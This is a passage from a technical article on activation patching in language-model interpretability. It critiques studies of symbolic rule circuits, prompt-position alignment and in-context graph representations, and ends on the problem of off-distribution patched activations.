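A head that always promotes the first item of the query, whatever the rule, could mislead this test. It promotes "fork" in the target and "glass" in either source, so patching it would raise the score even though it carries no information about the rule. Yang and colleagues also ran both comparisons with ABB as the target rule and averaged the results. With ABB as the target, the expected change is from the second item to the first, so the same head would lower the score by about as much. The average therefore removes most of the effect of heads that don't depend on the rule.

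In Llama-3.1 70B, changing the rule had an effect in early layers at the last item of each example, and then in middle layers at the final separator. Changing the answer also had an effect at the final separator, but in later layers. Dumas and colleagues and Variengien and Winsor found the same order for other tasks, with the task having its effect before the answer. The variables aren't perfectly abstract, since the outputs of the first two kinds of head were somewhat more alike when two prompts shared a token, even if the token played a different role in each.

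Yang and colleagues found similar circuits in three of the four model families they tested. The exception was GPT-2, which had low accuracy and few symbol abstraction heads.

Models can also do the task without the full circuit. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers from scratch on a version with one example and no separators. These models developed symbol abstraction heads, but instead of using induction and retrieval heads, they gradually changed the residual stream at the final position, moving the right query token into the part of the vector that determines the output.

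Li and Webb kept the example's third token the same when they changed the rule, so any effect at that position had to come from the token's role. They also found an effect at the final position but did not count it as clear evidence, because without separators the last input token differed between the two prompts. Yang and colleagues' prompts both end in a caret, which avoids this problem.

Another experiment by Li and Webb shows why measuring accuracy can't replace patching. At the third token, they subtracted the average activation for one role, added the average for the other, and counted how often the model switched to the other rule's answer. In a model trained with tokens that could play either role, 98% of answers switched, but almost none did in a model trained with each token in a fixed role. Both models were near-perfect on test prompts like those in training, but the second could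 succeed by memorizing which tokens were As and which were Bs.

### From ten examples to one

The two prompts in each of Yang and colleagues' pairs always have the same length. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, studied how additional examples affect the circuit, which required patching between prompts of different lengths. Gemma 2-2B's accuracy on ABA is 17% with one example and 99% with ten. The leading heads are largely the same in both cases, but their scores are up to eight times as high with ten examples. Wessel copied the outputs of these heads from ten-example runs into runs with one example or none to test whether the stronger signal would work in a shorter prompt.

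Every item in these prompts is a single token. An example takes up six tokens (three items, two carets and a line break), and the query takes up four. If we count from 0, and b is 1 for a model that puts a special start token before the text and 0 otherwise, then in a prompt with n examples

answer of example i = b + 6i + 4, where the first example has i = 0

final separator = b + 6n + 3

For Gemma, which has a start token, this gives:

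| | No examples | One example | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer of the last example | – | 5 | 59 |
| First item of the query | 1 | 7 | 61 |
| Second item of the query | 3 | 9 | 63 |
| Final separator | 4 | 10 | 64 |

The model predicts its answer at index 10 in the one-example prompt and at index 64 in the ten-example prompt. In the ten-example prompt, index 10 is the separator before the second example's answer, which is at index 11.

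Patching from index 10 to index 10 would copy a state that predicts a different answer. This state is the same as if the source prompt had ended there, after one complete example. The symbolic induction heads would carry no more evidence about the rule than the target already has. The retrieval heads would promote a word that appears in the source's second example but not in the target.

The patch would miss the position where the model combines the evidence from ten examples. Accuracy would hardly rise, and the only visible change would be a higher probability for a word from the source, which would look like strong evidence for copying. The problem would be worse with no examples in the target, because index 4 of the longer prompt comes before the first example is complete, when the model can't yet infer the rule.

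### Matching positions by role

Wessel instead matched positions by their role in the prompt. The single example in the target was also the last example in the source, and both prompts ended in the same query. Wessel patched abstraction heads at the example's answer, and induction and retrieval heads at the final separator. In Gemma, the matching position in the ten-example prompt is always 54 positions later (5 and 59, 10 and 64), the length of the nine extra examples.

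The choice of source example also matters. The first example has the same index as the one in the target, but no examples come before it, so its activations contain no information from the other nine. The last example's activations can contain that information because it comes after the other nine.

The indices also differ between models. Qwen 3-4B has no start token, so its positions are one lower than Gemma's. If a researcher reused Gemma's index 5 for Qwen, the patch would land on the line break after the example's answer.

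*Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) provides a simpler case of the same shift, using syllogisms. It puts a learned prefix of m vectors in front of a prompt and matches token i of the ordinary prompt with position i + m. For one group of 24 cases in a Gemma model, copying the activations at all the original prompt's positions in one layer removed 79% of the change the prefix caused, while copying only those at the final position removed about 1%. Even with correct alignment, a patch at the final position can miss an effect that is spread over the rest of the prompt.

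### Words, padding and rotated keys

A fixed shift works only if each word always takes the same number of tokens. If one word in the first nine examples splits into two tokens, the final separator moves to index 65 and index 64 holds the second item of the query. Counting back from the end would still find the separator, but a split word in the query would shift the positions of the query items before it. Wessel avoided this by using only words that are a single token and do not merge with the caret, and by checking the length of every prompt.

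Stricter filters make it possible to use words that split into several tokens. *What's in a Name?* (2026), which compares real and invented drug names, keeps a set of prompts only if the names and the full prompts have the same token counts in every version. This left 168 sets. Some faster methods also require matching counts. Edge attribution patching, which estimates the effects of many patches at once, subtracts one prompt's activations from the other's at each position, so the software toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) enforces equal counts.

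If two words must have different token counts, it is usually best to match their last tokens, because earlier tokens in a word don't have access to the whole word. In one test in *What's in a Name?*, patching the subject's last token had a peak effect of 0.176, compared with 0.004 for its first token.

In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) treat a word or phrase of any length as one unit and label it by its role in the prompt. For example, "war" is the subject in "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", and "Black Plague" is the subject in another prompt. They estimate the effect of each connection between tokens, add up the effects for each pair of labelled units, and average these sums over prompts.

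Ignoring positions can change which parts of a model seem important. If a connection helps at one position and hurts at another, its effects can cancel out in the total. Haklay and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small, using sentences where the model must work out who receives something. They ranked the connections once by totals that allow cancelling and once by totals that don't. The top 1% of the two lists differed by 17.1%, whereas lists made the same way from different samples of prompts differed by 3.9%.

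The labels must also be fine-grained enough. In a task about years, the human-made labels separated the first two digits of the starting year from the last two. A language model that designed labels without information about which tokens mattered put all four digits in one group. Small circuits found with its labels matched the full model's behaviour less well than those found with the human-made labels.

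Haklay and colleagues' method requires the same roles in the same order in every prompt, so it doesn't determine which example in a ten-example prompt should correspond to the only example in a one-example prompt. The experimenter has to decide that separately, as Wessel did.

Stretching one prompt to fit the other isn't a solution either. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) matches prompts of unequal length by interpolating between section headings, so the midpoint of a section in one prompt corresponds to the midpoint of the same section in the other. The headings keep each match within the right section, though not necessarily on the right word. Without headings, stretching the one-example prompt over the ten-example prompt would match the first and last tokens correctly but send the example's answer at index 5 to index 5 × 64 ÷ 10 = 32,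 which is a caret in the sixth example.

Padding can break an otherwise correct alignment. Software that runs prompts in a batch adds filler tokens to the shorter ones. If it adds 54 after the one-example prompt, the last index holds a filler token. Patching there has no effect on the prediction at index 10, and the researcher might conclude that the source contained nothing useful. If the filler goes before the prompt instead, the example's answer moves to index 59 and the final separator to 64, so both line up with the source. The model must still ignore the filler and start numbering positions at the first real token.

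Copying keys raises a further difficulty. The models in Wessel's experiments use rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query vector and key vector by an angle that depends on its position. If R_p is the rotation for position p, the attention score between a query vector q at position m and a key k at position n depends on

(R_m q) · (R_n k) = q · (R_{n−m} k)

With rotary position embeddings, position affects the attention score only through the distance between the query and the key. The last example's answer is five tokens before the final separator in both the ten-example prompt (positions 59 and 64) and the one-example prompt (positions 5 and 10). But if the experimenter saves the rotated key from position 59 and pastes it in at position 5, the attention score from the final separator at position 10 is computed as if the key were 49 tokens ahead. The model never attends to later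 tokens in normal use, so attention to the pasted key might collapse even if the key contained the right information.

Saving the key before the rotation, or rotating it back by 54 positions, fixes this. Values and head outputs aren't rotated, so Wessel's patches don't have this problem. The key swaps in Bakalova and colleagues' experiments don't have it either, because their prompts had equal token counts and each key stayed at its original position.

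### Did the patch move the rule or the answer?

The table shows Wessel's results for ABA prompts with one example, as percentage accuracy on 200 prompts. In every row except the one for different tokens, the source is a ten-example prompt with the same rule and query as the target.

| Heads patched | Gemma 2-2B | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen 3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5 | 59.5 | 27.0 |
| Abstraction | 19.5 | 82.0 | 57.0 |
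| Induction | 70.5 | 83.0 | 82.5 |
| Induction, source with different tokens | 54.0 | 83.0 | 56.0 |
| Retrieval | 67.0 | 84.5 | 86.0 |
| All three stages | 87.5 | 94.5 | 95.5 |
| Random other heads | 9.0 | 66.5 | 30.0 |

Patching all three stages raised Gemma's accuracy from 17% to 88%, but this doesn't show that the patch transferred a rule. The source and target prompts follow the same rule and end in the same query, so they have the same answer. As with the similar pairs described earlier, the patch could have transferred that answer instead.

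Wessel argues that patching the retrieval heads does not simply inject the answer, because accuracy should then reach the 99% that Gemma achieves with ten examples. Accuracy reached only 67%, which Wessel takes as a sign that the improvement depends on computing the rule in earlier stages.

An injected answer can lose, contrary to what the argument assumes, because the patch replaces only a few heads. The rest of the target run still works from one example and may favour the wrong word. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the wrong word's lead over the right one is spread evenly across prompts from −1 to 5 logits. The model is then right on one-sixth of them, or 17%. Now suppose the retrieval heads carry only the literal answer, and patching them adds 3 logits to it. The model becomes right wherever the wrong word led by less than 3, which is four-sixths of the prompts, or 67%. A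 patch that contains no rule can therefore produce exactly the result Wessel found.

Wessel also offers a different explanation for the gap between 88% and 99%. The method finds only heads that respond to a difference between the rules, so it may miss others that support both. If missed heads explain the gap, the gap isn't evidence that the patch moved a rule.

The retrieval result is easiest to explain as a transferred answer. Wessel selected the retrieval heads with the prompt pair that changes the answer but not the rule, because patching these heads moves a token. Replacing their outputs also bypasses the lookup they would do with the target's variables. The same applies when the target has no examples, where patching retrieval heads raised Llama's accuracy on ABA from 2.5% to 48%.

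Two other rows of the table provide better evidence for the rule. The first is for abstraction heads, whose activations come from the last example's answer at index 59. The query begins at index 61, so these activations can't contain its answer, even though that answer is the same in both prompts. Patching them raised accuracy by 30 points in Qwen and 22.5 in Llama (where patching random heads raised it by 7), but by only 3 in Gemma. They may transfer a clearer label for the example's third item, since Yang and colleagues found that abstraction heads attended to the matching item more sharply in the second example than in the first.

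### The same rule with different tokens

The second is the row in which the source follows the same rule but shares no words with the target. Wessel ran this control for the induction heads. A literal answer from such a source would be wrong in the target, so copying it could only lower accuracy. The share of the improvement that remains in Gemma is

(54.0 − 16.5) ÷ (70.5 − 16.5) = 69%

The corresponding figures are 100% in Llama and 52% in Qwen. For ABB prompts, they are 78% in Gemma, 91% in Llama and 44% in Qwen. Llama's 91% reflects a difference of 1.5 percentage points, well within the sampling error for 200 prompts.

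The lost share may not all be due to copying. Some of it may come from answer information that the induction heads carry when the queries match, but unfamiliar words from the source could also interfere with the target's computation and lower accuracy. In that case, 69% understates how much of the effect comes from the rule. Recording how often the patched model answers with a word from the source would help separate these explanations.

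This control excludes a literal answer, but not every other alternative to the rule. Ten examples of either ABA or ABB also show that the answer repeats one of the two query words. A signal that only strengthened the tendency to repeat a query word could raise accuracy on both rules in a one-example target, because the target's own example would still indicate which word to repeat.

Targets with no examples are more informative because they give no indication of the rule. Wessel patched the same queries from an ABA source and from an ABB source. If the patch carried no information that distinguished the sources, the model would give the same answers in both cases, so its accuracies for ABA (where the first item is correct) and ABB (where the second item is correct) could add up to at most 100%. With all the available stages patched in Gemma, the accuracies were 56% for ABA and 72.5% for ABB,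 which add up to 128.5%. The patch therefore did carry such information, but because the queries matched, that information could have been the answer rather than the rule.

With different tokens in the source, the accuracies from the induction heads were 23% and 36.5%. These add up to only 59.5%, so they can't alone rule out a general tendency to repeat a query word. That tendency is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Wessel chose these heads for responding to a change of rule. Reporting both kinds of answer for each source would show whether the heads carry the rule, as the margin did for the months. If they do, an ABA source should produce more first-item answers than an ABB source.

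Function vectors provide some further support, because averaging removes any particular answer from them. Wessel built one from ten-example prompts and added it at high strength to prompts without examples, which raised accuracy on ABA from 1% to 86%. With the retrieval heads removed, accuracy rose only to 13%. This fits a circuit in which later heads use a transferred rule to choose a token from the target's query.

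A more direct test would extend Yang and colleagues' first pair to prompts of different lengths. The source would be a ten-example ABB prompt ending in "glass ^ fork ^", and the target would be only "fork ^ glass ^". The model would output "fork" if the patch transferred the answer and "glass" if it transferred the rule. With an ABA source ending in the same query, the two predictions would be reversed. A general tendency to repeat a query word would give the same mixture of answers with both sources. Wessel used pairs of this kind to find the heads, but both prompts had the same number of examples.

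## Patching between random walks on a grid and on a ring

In ABA and ABB prompts, a short rule determines the next word. In a random-walk prompt, a graph determines which words can come next. Each word occupies a point on a grid or a ring, and the prompt lists the words in the order a walk visits them, moving to a neighbouring word at each step. The model has to continue with a neighbour of the last word. It could copy a word that followed the last word earlier in the prompt, or it could infer the layout of the graph and use it to find the neighbours.

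### A grid inside the model

The dispute began with Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*. They arranged 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a 4×4 grid and gave Llama-3.1-8B random walks over the grid. For rings, they used randomly chosen pairs of neighbours instead of a walk. They measured accuracy as the total probability the model assigns to valid neighbours.

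To see how the model represented the words, they averaged the residual stream over each word's occurrences in the latest 50 tokens. They applied principal component analysis (PCA) to these averages to find the directions along which they varied most. As the walk grew longer, a plot of the averages along the first two directions took on the shape of the grid.

They measured the match with the Dirichlet energy,

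energy = Σ A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖²

where h_i is the average vector for word i, and A_ij is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 if not. The energy is low when neighbours have similar vectors. It reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to climb quickly, so Park and colleagues concluded that the model learns the structure first and then uses it to make valid predictions.

They also considered copying. Their "memorization" baseline names a valid neighbour as soon as the current word has appeared once before. With n words and l tokens of context, they put the probability of this at

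1 − ((n − 1) ÷ n)^l

For a grid of 25 words, this passes 98% after 100 tokens. The model's accuracy instead rose slowly at first and then faster. That rules out a perfect copier, but an induction head whose predictions get stronger each time a pair of words recurs could also start slowly.

### Copying and neighbour mixing

Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, pointed out that a random walk only ever steps between neighbours. Any word that followed the current one before is therefore a valid answer, and an induction circuit can do the task without a map. Arditi reproduced the 4×4 experiment with walks of 1,400 tokens and set the outputs of selected heads to zero:

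| Heads removed | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| Top 4 induction heads | 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 0.30 |
| 32 random other heads | 0.85 |

The induction heads clearly matter. The previous-token heads are weaker evidence in the dispute, because a model that inferred the graph would also have to find out which words stood next to each other. Without its top 32 induction heads, the model was still about twice as accurate as random guessing among the 16 words, which scores 0.19, and its accuracy kept rising as the walk went on. The remaining, weaker induction heads or a second mechanism could account for this. The ablations therefore don't establish the conference abstract's claim that induction circuits "fully" explain performance.

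Arditi's explanation of the grid shape is separate. Removing the induction heads left the shape intact, while removing the previous-token heads destroyed it. These heads mix in the preceding word, which in a random walk is always a neighbour. Averaged over many occurrences, each word's vector becomes a mixture of itself and its neighbours. To test whether this is enough, Arditi gave each of the 16 words a random vector e_i and applied one step of mixing,

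new e_i = e_i + average of e_j over the neighbours j of word i

PCA of the original vectors showed no structure, but PCA of the mixed vectors showed a clear grid.

The reason is easiest to see on a ring of 16 words. If a pattern of values rises and falls k times around the ring, one step of mixing multiplies it by 1 + cos(2πk/16). This factor is 1.92 for a single rise and fall, and 0 for a pattern that alternates from word to word. Mixing thus strengthens smooth patterns and weakens or removes rough ones, and plotting the two smoothest patterns against each other gives a ring. Mixing also lowers the Dirichlet energy relative to the overall spread of the vectors. Both of Park and colleagues' observations about geometry can therefore arise in a model that never represents the graph as a whole.

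Another of their results fits this too. When they put the days of the week on a ring in scrambled order, the first two PCA directions kept the usual order of the week and the next two showed the scrambled ring. Mixing adds a new pattern to what the vectors already contain, so a strong pattern from training can still occupy the first PCA directions.

Arditi lists several gaps in the explanation. Real heads transform what they copy instead of simply adding the previous word's vector. Previous-token heads are active from the start of the walk, yet the grid appears only after many tokens. The experiments cover only the 4×4 grid, where copying pairs of words is enough.

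Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, tested whether the geometry contributes to accuracy. Removing a three-dimensional subspace that contained the grid shape lowered accuracy from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 89.7%. Removing 32 "copy heads", which seem from the numbers to be Arditi's previous-token heads, lowered accuracy to 28%. Removing both the heads and the subspace lowered it to 20%, close to the chance level of 18.8%. Ransome concludes that the geometry is a significant part of how these heads help the model.

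That fairly corrects the idea that the geometry is a mere by-product, but it doesn't show that the model uses a map. An induction head needs information about which word preceded each position, and neighbour mixing may write this information into the subspace that Ransome removed. Removing directions found by PCA can also delete other information stored in them. Another of Ransome's results supports the mixing explanation. When the same 16 words were moved to new places on the grid, the subspace changed almost completely, as expected if each word's vector depends on its neighbours.

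### Using the map for something else

A map would be useful for more than predicting the next word. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested this on three Gemma 3 models and one OLMo 2 model in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*. In one condition, the walk began the model's own reply, and the model continued it. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, with a few formatting tokens between its last word and the model's answer.

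The models reliably named a valid neighbour in the first condition but struggled in the second, even though the geometry was at least as clear there. Lepori and colleagues call such representations largely "inert", meaning that they are present in the model but not available for the task.

A literal induction circuit would behave in much the same way. When the model continues the walk directly, the current token is a word that has appeared many times before, so the induction head can look up what followed it. A formatting mark has no earlier occurrence within the walk to look up. To continue after such a mark, a model with a usable map would only need the position where the walk stopped.

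In the second task, the walk is followed by examples that each map a word to the word two rows below it, then by a new word for the model to map. Copying neighbours can't solve this task because the two words in a pair are never next to each other in the walk. On the 4×4 grid, the models reached about 40% accuracy.

Even this may not require a map. The rule yields only eight pairs on that grid, and their 16 words are all different. The prompt shows six pairs and the query, which leaves three unused words, so a model that picks one of them at random is right 33% of the time. When the prompt included each word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75%, so much of the difficulty was in using the layout rather than learning the rule.

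Models that write out their reasoning may have another way to build a map. Lepori and colleagues tested four such models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some did fairly well when the words lay on a line, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. When given the coordinates, the two Gemini models made almost no errors.

### Two graphs in competition

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) applied activation patching to the dispute. They again used Llama-3.1-8B, and compared a 4×4 grid, which has 24 edges, with a ring of 16 words, which has 16 edges. They argue that the model both infers structure and copies. They give three kinds of evidence, and only the third involves patching.

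For the first, they mixed stretches of grid walk and ring walk in one prompt and fitted a belief model like the one Bigelow and colleagues used. It sets the model's initial log odds for graph k at

b_k = b₀ − λC_k

where C_k is the number of bits needed to list the graph's edges, 96 for the grid and 64 for the ring. A positive λ would mean that the model starts out biased against complex graphs. Kowalyshyn and colleagues found a positive λ and argue that induction heads would give a value near zero.

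With only two graphs, though, the equation reduces to b_ring − b_grid = 32λ, and any other difference between the graphs could have produced this gap in starting points. One candidate is how often pairs recur. A given step, such as "apple" to "bird", makes up 1/32 of the steps in a ring walk and 1/48 in a grid walk, so an induction head has one and a half times as many examples of it to use on the ring.

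The second argument is geometric. In prompts with equal shares of both walks, they report that the shapes of both graphs can be recovered from separate PCA directions, whereas they would expect copying to produce a single blend. The directions are orthogonal, but this adds no evidence because PCA always returns orthogonal directions. Their own energy measure, which is lower when the match to the graph is closer, rose from 0.785 with a short context to 0.828 with 1,400 tokens. The rise is within the reported spread of 0.076, but it does not show the growing match that they describe.

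### Patching the final state

The third kind of evidence is causal. Kowalyshyn and colleagues made 200 pairs of prompts, each with 1,400 tokens. The clean prompt is a walk on the grid, the corrupted prompt is a walk on the ring, and both end in the same word. To control the last word, the researchers started a walk from it and reversed the order, which works because a walk can cross every edge in either direction. They score the model's output with a contrast:

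Δ = mean logit of the last word's grid neighbours − mean logit of its ring neighbours

They then copied the entire residual stream at the final position from the grid run into the ring run, patching after one layer at a time. The last column of the table shows a second contrast, in logits, for grid neighbours of the final word that had never appeared next to it in the ring walk.

| Patched after layer | Normalized patching effect | Contrast for "held-out" edges |
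|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.598 | −2.814 |
| 26 | 0.860 | 0.492 |
| 30 | 0.987 | 2.000 |

The paper concludes that late-layer states control which graph the model uses. It takes the positive contrast at layers 26 and 30 as evidence against the model simply replaying pairs seen in the prompt, but treats the contrast's late appearance as a sign that those pairs still matter. In the paper's dual-mechanism account, the model uses stored pairs and a representation of the graph in parallel, and the residual stream combines them before the prediction.

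The account may be correct, but a model that only copies would produce a table much like this one.

The effect of 0.987 is almost guaranteed. The next-token logits depend only on the final position's vector after the last layer, so replacing that vector with the one from the clean run would reproduce the clean output and give an effect of exactly 1, regardless of what the vector contains or how the model computed it. The model's layers are numbered 0 to 31, so a patch after layer 30 leaves only one layer in which the ring walk can still influence the answer.

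Patching after layer 16 is more informative because 15 layers remain and 0.598 is a large effect at that depth. It shows that information specific to the grid run has reached the final position by then, but not whether that information is a map or a list of words the model has already looked up. Dumas and colleagues patched the same kind of state in Llama 2 7B, which also has 32 layers, and found literal answers from layer 17 onwards.

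If both walks end in the same word, we can't tell whether the patch moves the grid run's answer or the grid's layout, as in the earlier example where both prompts end in "fast". Suppose both walks end in "apple", whose neighbours are "bird" and "house" on the grid and "sun" and "rock" on the ring. The model will favour "bird" and "house" in either case.

Ending the two walks in different words would show whether the patch moves an answer or the layout. If the grid walk ends in "apple" and the ring walk in "math", the patched model would favour the grid neighbours of "apple" if the patch moved an answer, and those of "math" if it moved the layout. This is a hard test for the inference account, because one vector would have to carry the whole layout. A model might store the layout across the positions of the walk, so a failure wouldn't rule out that it has one.

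Patching between two rings that have the same words in a different order would also give an effect near 1 in late layers, so the effect isn't specific to grids and rings. Running that comparison would show how much of the effect depends on "graph family", the paper's term, and how much depends on particular neighbours.

### Edges that only one walk has crossed

The contrast for held-out edges was meant to rule out copying. For each final word, Kowalyshyn and colleagues divided its grid neighbours into those that had appeared next to it in the corrupted prompt and those that hadn't. If a patch makes words in the second group more likely, the model can't have copied them from the corrupted prompt.

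But the patched vector comes from the clean prompt, where the model has had plenty of opportunity to copy them. The grid's 24 edges can each be crossed in two directions, which makes 48 possible steps. A walk of 1,400 words has 1,399 steps, so on average it takes each of them

1,399 ÷ 48 ≈ 29 times

In the clean run, an induction head at the final "apple" would find about 29 places where "bird" followed "apple". If the head has retrieved "bird" by the layer the researchers patch, the patch carries "bird" into the ring run, where it counts as a success on a held-out edge.

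The corrupted prompt can contain only steps along the ring. A random walk on a ring of 16 words takes about 120 steps on average to visit every word, so after 1,399 steps it has almost certainly crossed every edge. "Held out" therefore means little more than "in the grid but not in the ring". This is an inference from the published protocol, not an experimental result, and it shows only that copying could explain the positive contrast.

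Copying can also explain the delay. A normalized effect doesn't show whether the model favours grid or ring neighbours. Suppose Δ is −8 in the ring run and +4 in the grid run. A patch that closes 60% of the gap raises Δ to −0.8, so the model still favours the ring's neighbours. After layer 16, the remaining layers can still retrieve ring neighbours from the ring walk, and a later patch leaves fewer layers to do so.

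### Steering towards the grid

Kowalyshyn and colleagues also tried a weaker intervention than patching, which replaces everything at one position. They averaged the final-position states over 1,000 grid contexts and 1,000 ring contexts, subtracted the ring average from the grid average, and added a multiple α of this difference to the final position of 500 new ring prompts. The table gives the effects averaged over layers 20–28.

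| Vector added | α = 1 | α = 5 | α = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid minus ring | 0.087 | 0.449 | −0.192 |
| Random, same length | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.016 |
| Grid minus ring, labels shuffled | −0.002 | −0.006 | 0.010 |

The controls serve their purpose. They show that the vector's direction matters, since an equally large push in a random direction does almost nothing. The authors take the result as evidence for a broad signal for the type of graph, alongside finer information that one vector can't capture. Most of the difference between the runs must be this finer information, since adding the average difference at its natural strength (α = 1) closes only 9% of the gap.

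The controls can't show whether the vector makes grid neighbours more likely. As with "Paris" and "Rome", the contrast also rises if the model only loses its preference for the alternative, here the ring neighbours. Suppose Δ is +6 in the grid run and −6 in the ring run. A vector that removes this preference but contains nothing about the grid would bring Δ to 0 and score 0.5, slightly more than the largest effect in the table.

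Such a vector is plausible because the next word in a ring walk is always one of two, while in a grid walk it is one of two, three or four. The difference between the averages could therefore encode how confident the prediction should be, and adding it would lower the model's confidence in the ring's neighbours. The logits for held-out edges were reportedly much harder to steer, which fits this explanation.

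Reporting the two mean logits separately would settle the matter. Comparing graphs that differ in shape but not in the number of neighbours would also help. One option is to compare a grid that wraps round at its borders with a ring in which each word also connects to the words two places away, since every word has four neighbours in both.

### Withholding a step from both walks

A better test of copying would also leave some steps out of the clean prompt. If "bird" never follows "apple" in either walk and a patch still makes "bird" more likely after "apple", no head can have copied that pair.

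On an ordinary grid, this creates a new problem. Suppose "apple" has three neighbours. A walk of 1,400 words visits it about 87 times, and if the step to "bird" were allowed, the chance of never taking it would be (2/3)^87, far below one in a trillion. A model that infers the graph well should therefore treat the two words as unconnected, so its failure to predict "bird" would be evidence for inference rather than against it.

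*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (Hosseini, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a design that avoids the problem. Each of the 16 points in its latent grid stands for four related words, such as four animals or four foods. The walk moves between the points, but the prompt shows only one of the four words at each step, chosen at random. Two neighbouring points can therefore produce 16 different pairs of words in each direction. In a prompt of 2,048 words, each of these pairs occurs 2,047 ÷ (48 × 16) ≈ 2.7 times on average. The chance that a given pair never occurs is around 7%, so a missing pair is no longer strong evidence that two points are unconnected.

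Hosseini and colleagues withheld certain pairs from the context, then inserted them at the end and measured Gemma-2-27B's predictions. The predictions favoured words from neighbouring points over other words by 2.2 standard deviations more than they did after a short context, but by 0.78 standard deviations less than when the pairs had occurred in the context. The researchers conclude that the model infers the missing steps from the hidden grid.

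This is better evidence for inference than the held-out edges above, because the words of a withheld pair never follow each other in any of the prompts used. But the model could still copy by similarity. If the context lacks "dog → bread" but contains "cat → bread", a head that treats "dog" and "cat" as alike can look up "cat" and copy "bread". This requires only the model's knowledge from training that both are animals, and nothing about the grid. Grouping unrelated words under each point would remove this shortcut, because the model could then learn that the words belong together only from the walk.

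A smaller concern is that the scoring, as the methods describe it, compares the logits of the neighbouring words as a set with those of the other words. The set may include words that followed the current word in the context, and a literal induction head would raise their logits. The logit of the withheld word alone would be more informative.

Hosseini and colleagues offer a second argument against copying, based on an ordinary 6×6 grid. The model predicted a five-word test walk almost equally well whether or not the whole walk had occurred earlier. But they had excluded only repeats of four or more words. Each single step had occurred about eight or nine times on average (1,023 steps over 120 possibilities), and an induction head can copy from repeats of a single step.

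They also say they made no causal interventions, so the study shows what the model predicts but not which activations are responsible. Patching could build on the study by using walks on two latent grids as the clean and corrupted prompts, with the same groups of unrelated words arranged differently on each grid. Both prompts would end in the same word and lack the same pair. If a patch in the middle layers made the withheld word more likely than equally frequent words from points that aren't neighbours, copying a literal pair could not explain the result.

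### Two mechanisms, two different patches

Another patching study, which Kowalyshyn and colleagues cite, supports the idea that in-context learning combines two mechanisms. In *Task Schema and Binding*, Kim claims a double dissociation between recognizing the type of task and storing particular pairings.

The term comes from neuropsychology. If damage to one brain area impairs speech but not comprehension, and damage to another impairs comprehension but not speech, the two abilities probably depend on different mechanisms. The argument needs four measurements, because each kind of damage has to be tested on each ability. Kim's main comparison contains two:

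| | Probability shifts towards foods | "Basketball" becomes the top answer |
|---|---|---|
| Patch a late MLP output | 100% of trials | – |
| Patch the whole residual stream | – | 62% of trials |

Kim patched the task type, or "schema", by copying only the output of a late MLP layer from the food prompt into the sport prompt mentioned earlier. Kim patched the pairing, or "binding", by copying the entire residual stream after layer 22 of the 24-layer OPT-1.3B from the prompt that pairs Tim with basketball into the one that pairs him with tennis.

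The empty cells matter because the second intervention contains much of the first. The residual stream includes the MLP outputs of earlier layers, so copying all of it would probably move the task type as well. If so, the second patch moves more than the first rather than acting on a separate mechanism. The binding patch is another late patch of a whole state, so we can infer little from its success about where or how the model stores pairings.

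The two tests also define success differently. A schema patch succeeds if the total probability of 50 food words rises, while a binding patch succeeds only if one particular word becomes the most likely. Suppose a schema patch raises the food words from 1% to 6%, and a binding patch raises "basketball" from 1% to 45% while "tennis" remains at 50%. The schema patch counts as a success and the binding patch as a failure, although the binding patch raised its target by 44 percentage points and the schema patch by only 5. The scoring alone could therefore produce a gap between 100% and 62%.

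The schema test also doesn't rule out that the patch carries a literal answer. If the source run would have answered "pizza", a patch that carries "pizza" raises the total for food words. Removing the source's answer and the answers in its examples from the list of 50 would correct for this.

Kim has stronger evidence that late MLP outputs can carry a task. In Llama 2 7B, adding a late MLP output from prompts that pair animals with sounds raised the probability of the correct answer on queries without examples from 0.3% to 68.5%. Adding a random vector of the same length raised it to 2.4%. But this experiment tests only one of the two proposed mechanisms.

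The explanation for the 62% is less certain. Kim argues that pairings transfer poorly when the model already has strong expectations about the answer. But a table in the paper gives 83.3% success for tasks with strong expectations and 41.7% for tasks with weak ones, and a later passage reverses these figures.

A fair comparison would patch the same kinds of activation for both purposes, such as MLP and attention outputs at the same layers, and score every patch on both task type and pairing by the same standard. Two mechanisms would be a good explanation if one patch changed the task type but not the pairing, and the other did the reverse.

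## Activations that no ordinary prompt produces

A patched run combines activations from two prompts. The model may often produce each set of activations separately but never both together. The combined state is then off-distribution, meaning that ordinary text doesn't produce it. Training didn't prepare the later layers for such a state, so a change in the output may come from the unusual combination rather than from the information in the patch.

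Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose an activation has two coordinates and always lies within a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both allowed, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, √2 ≈ 1.41 from its centre. They prove that if the natural (unpatched) activations form a convex set, swapping coordinates between them always gives a point in the set only when the set is a box aligned with the coordinate axes, meaning that the coordinates vary independently. Similarly, if the outputs of two attention heads normally change together, patching only one head can create a pair of outputs that never occurs without patching.

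### Noise and matched words

Zhang and Nanda raised this concern in 2023 about a common way of corrupting prompts. Researchers often added Gaussian noise to the subject's token embeddings, the vectors that the residual stream starts with, instead of replacing a subject such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". The noise had three times the standard deviation of the embeddings.

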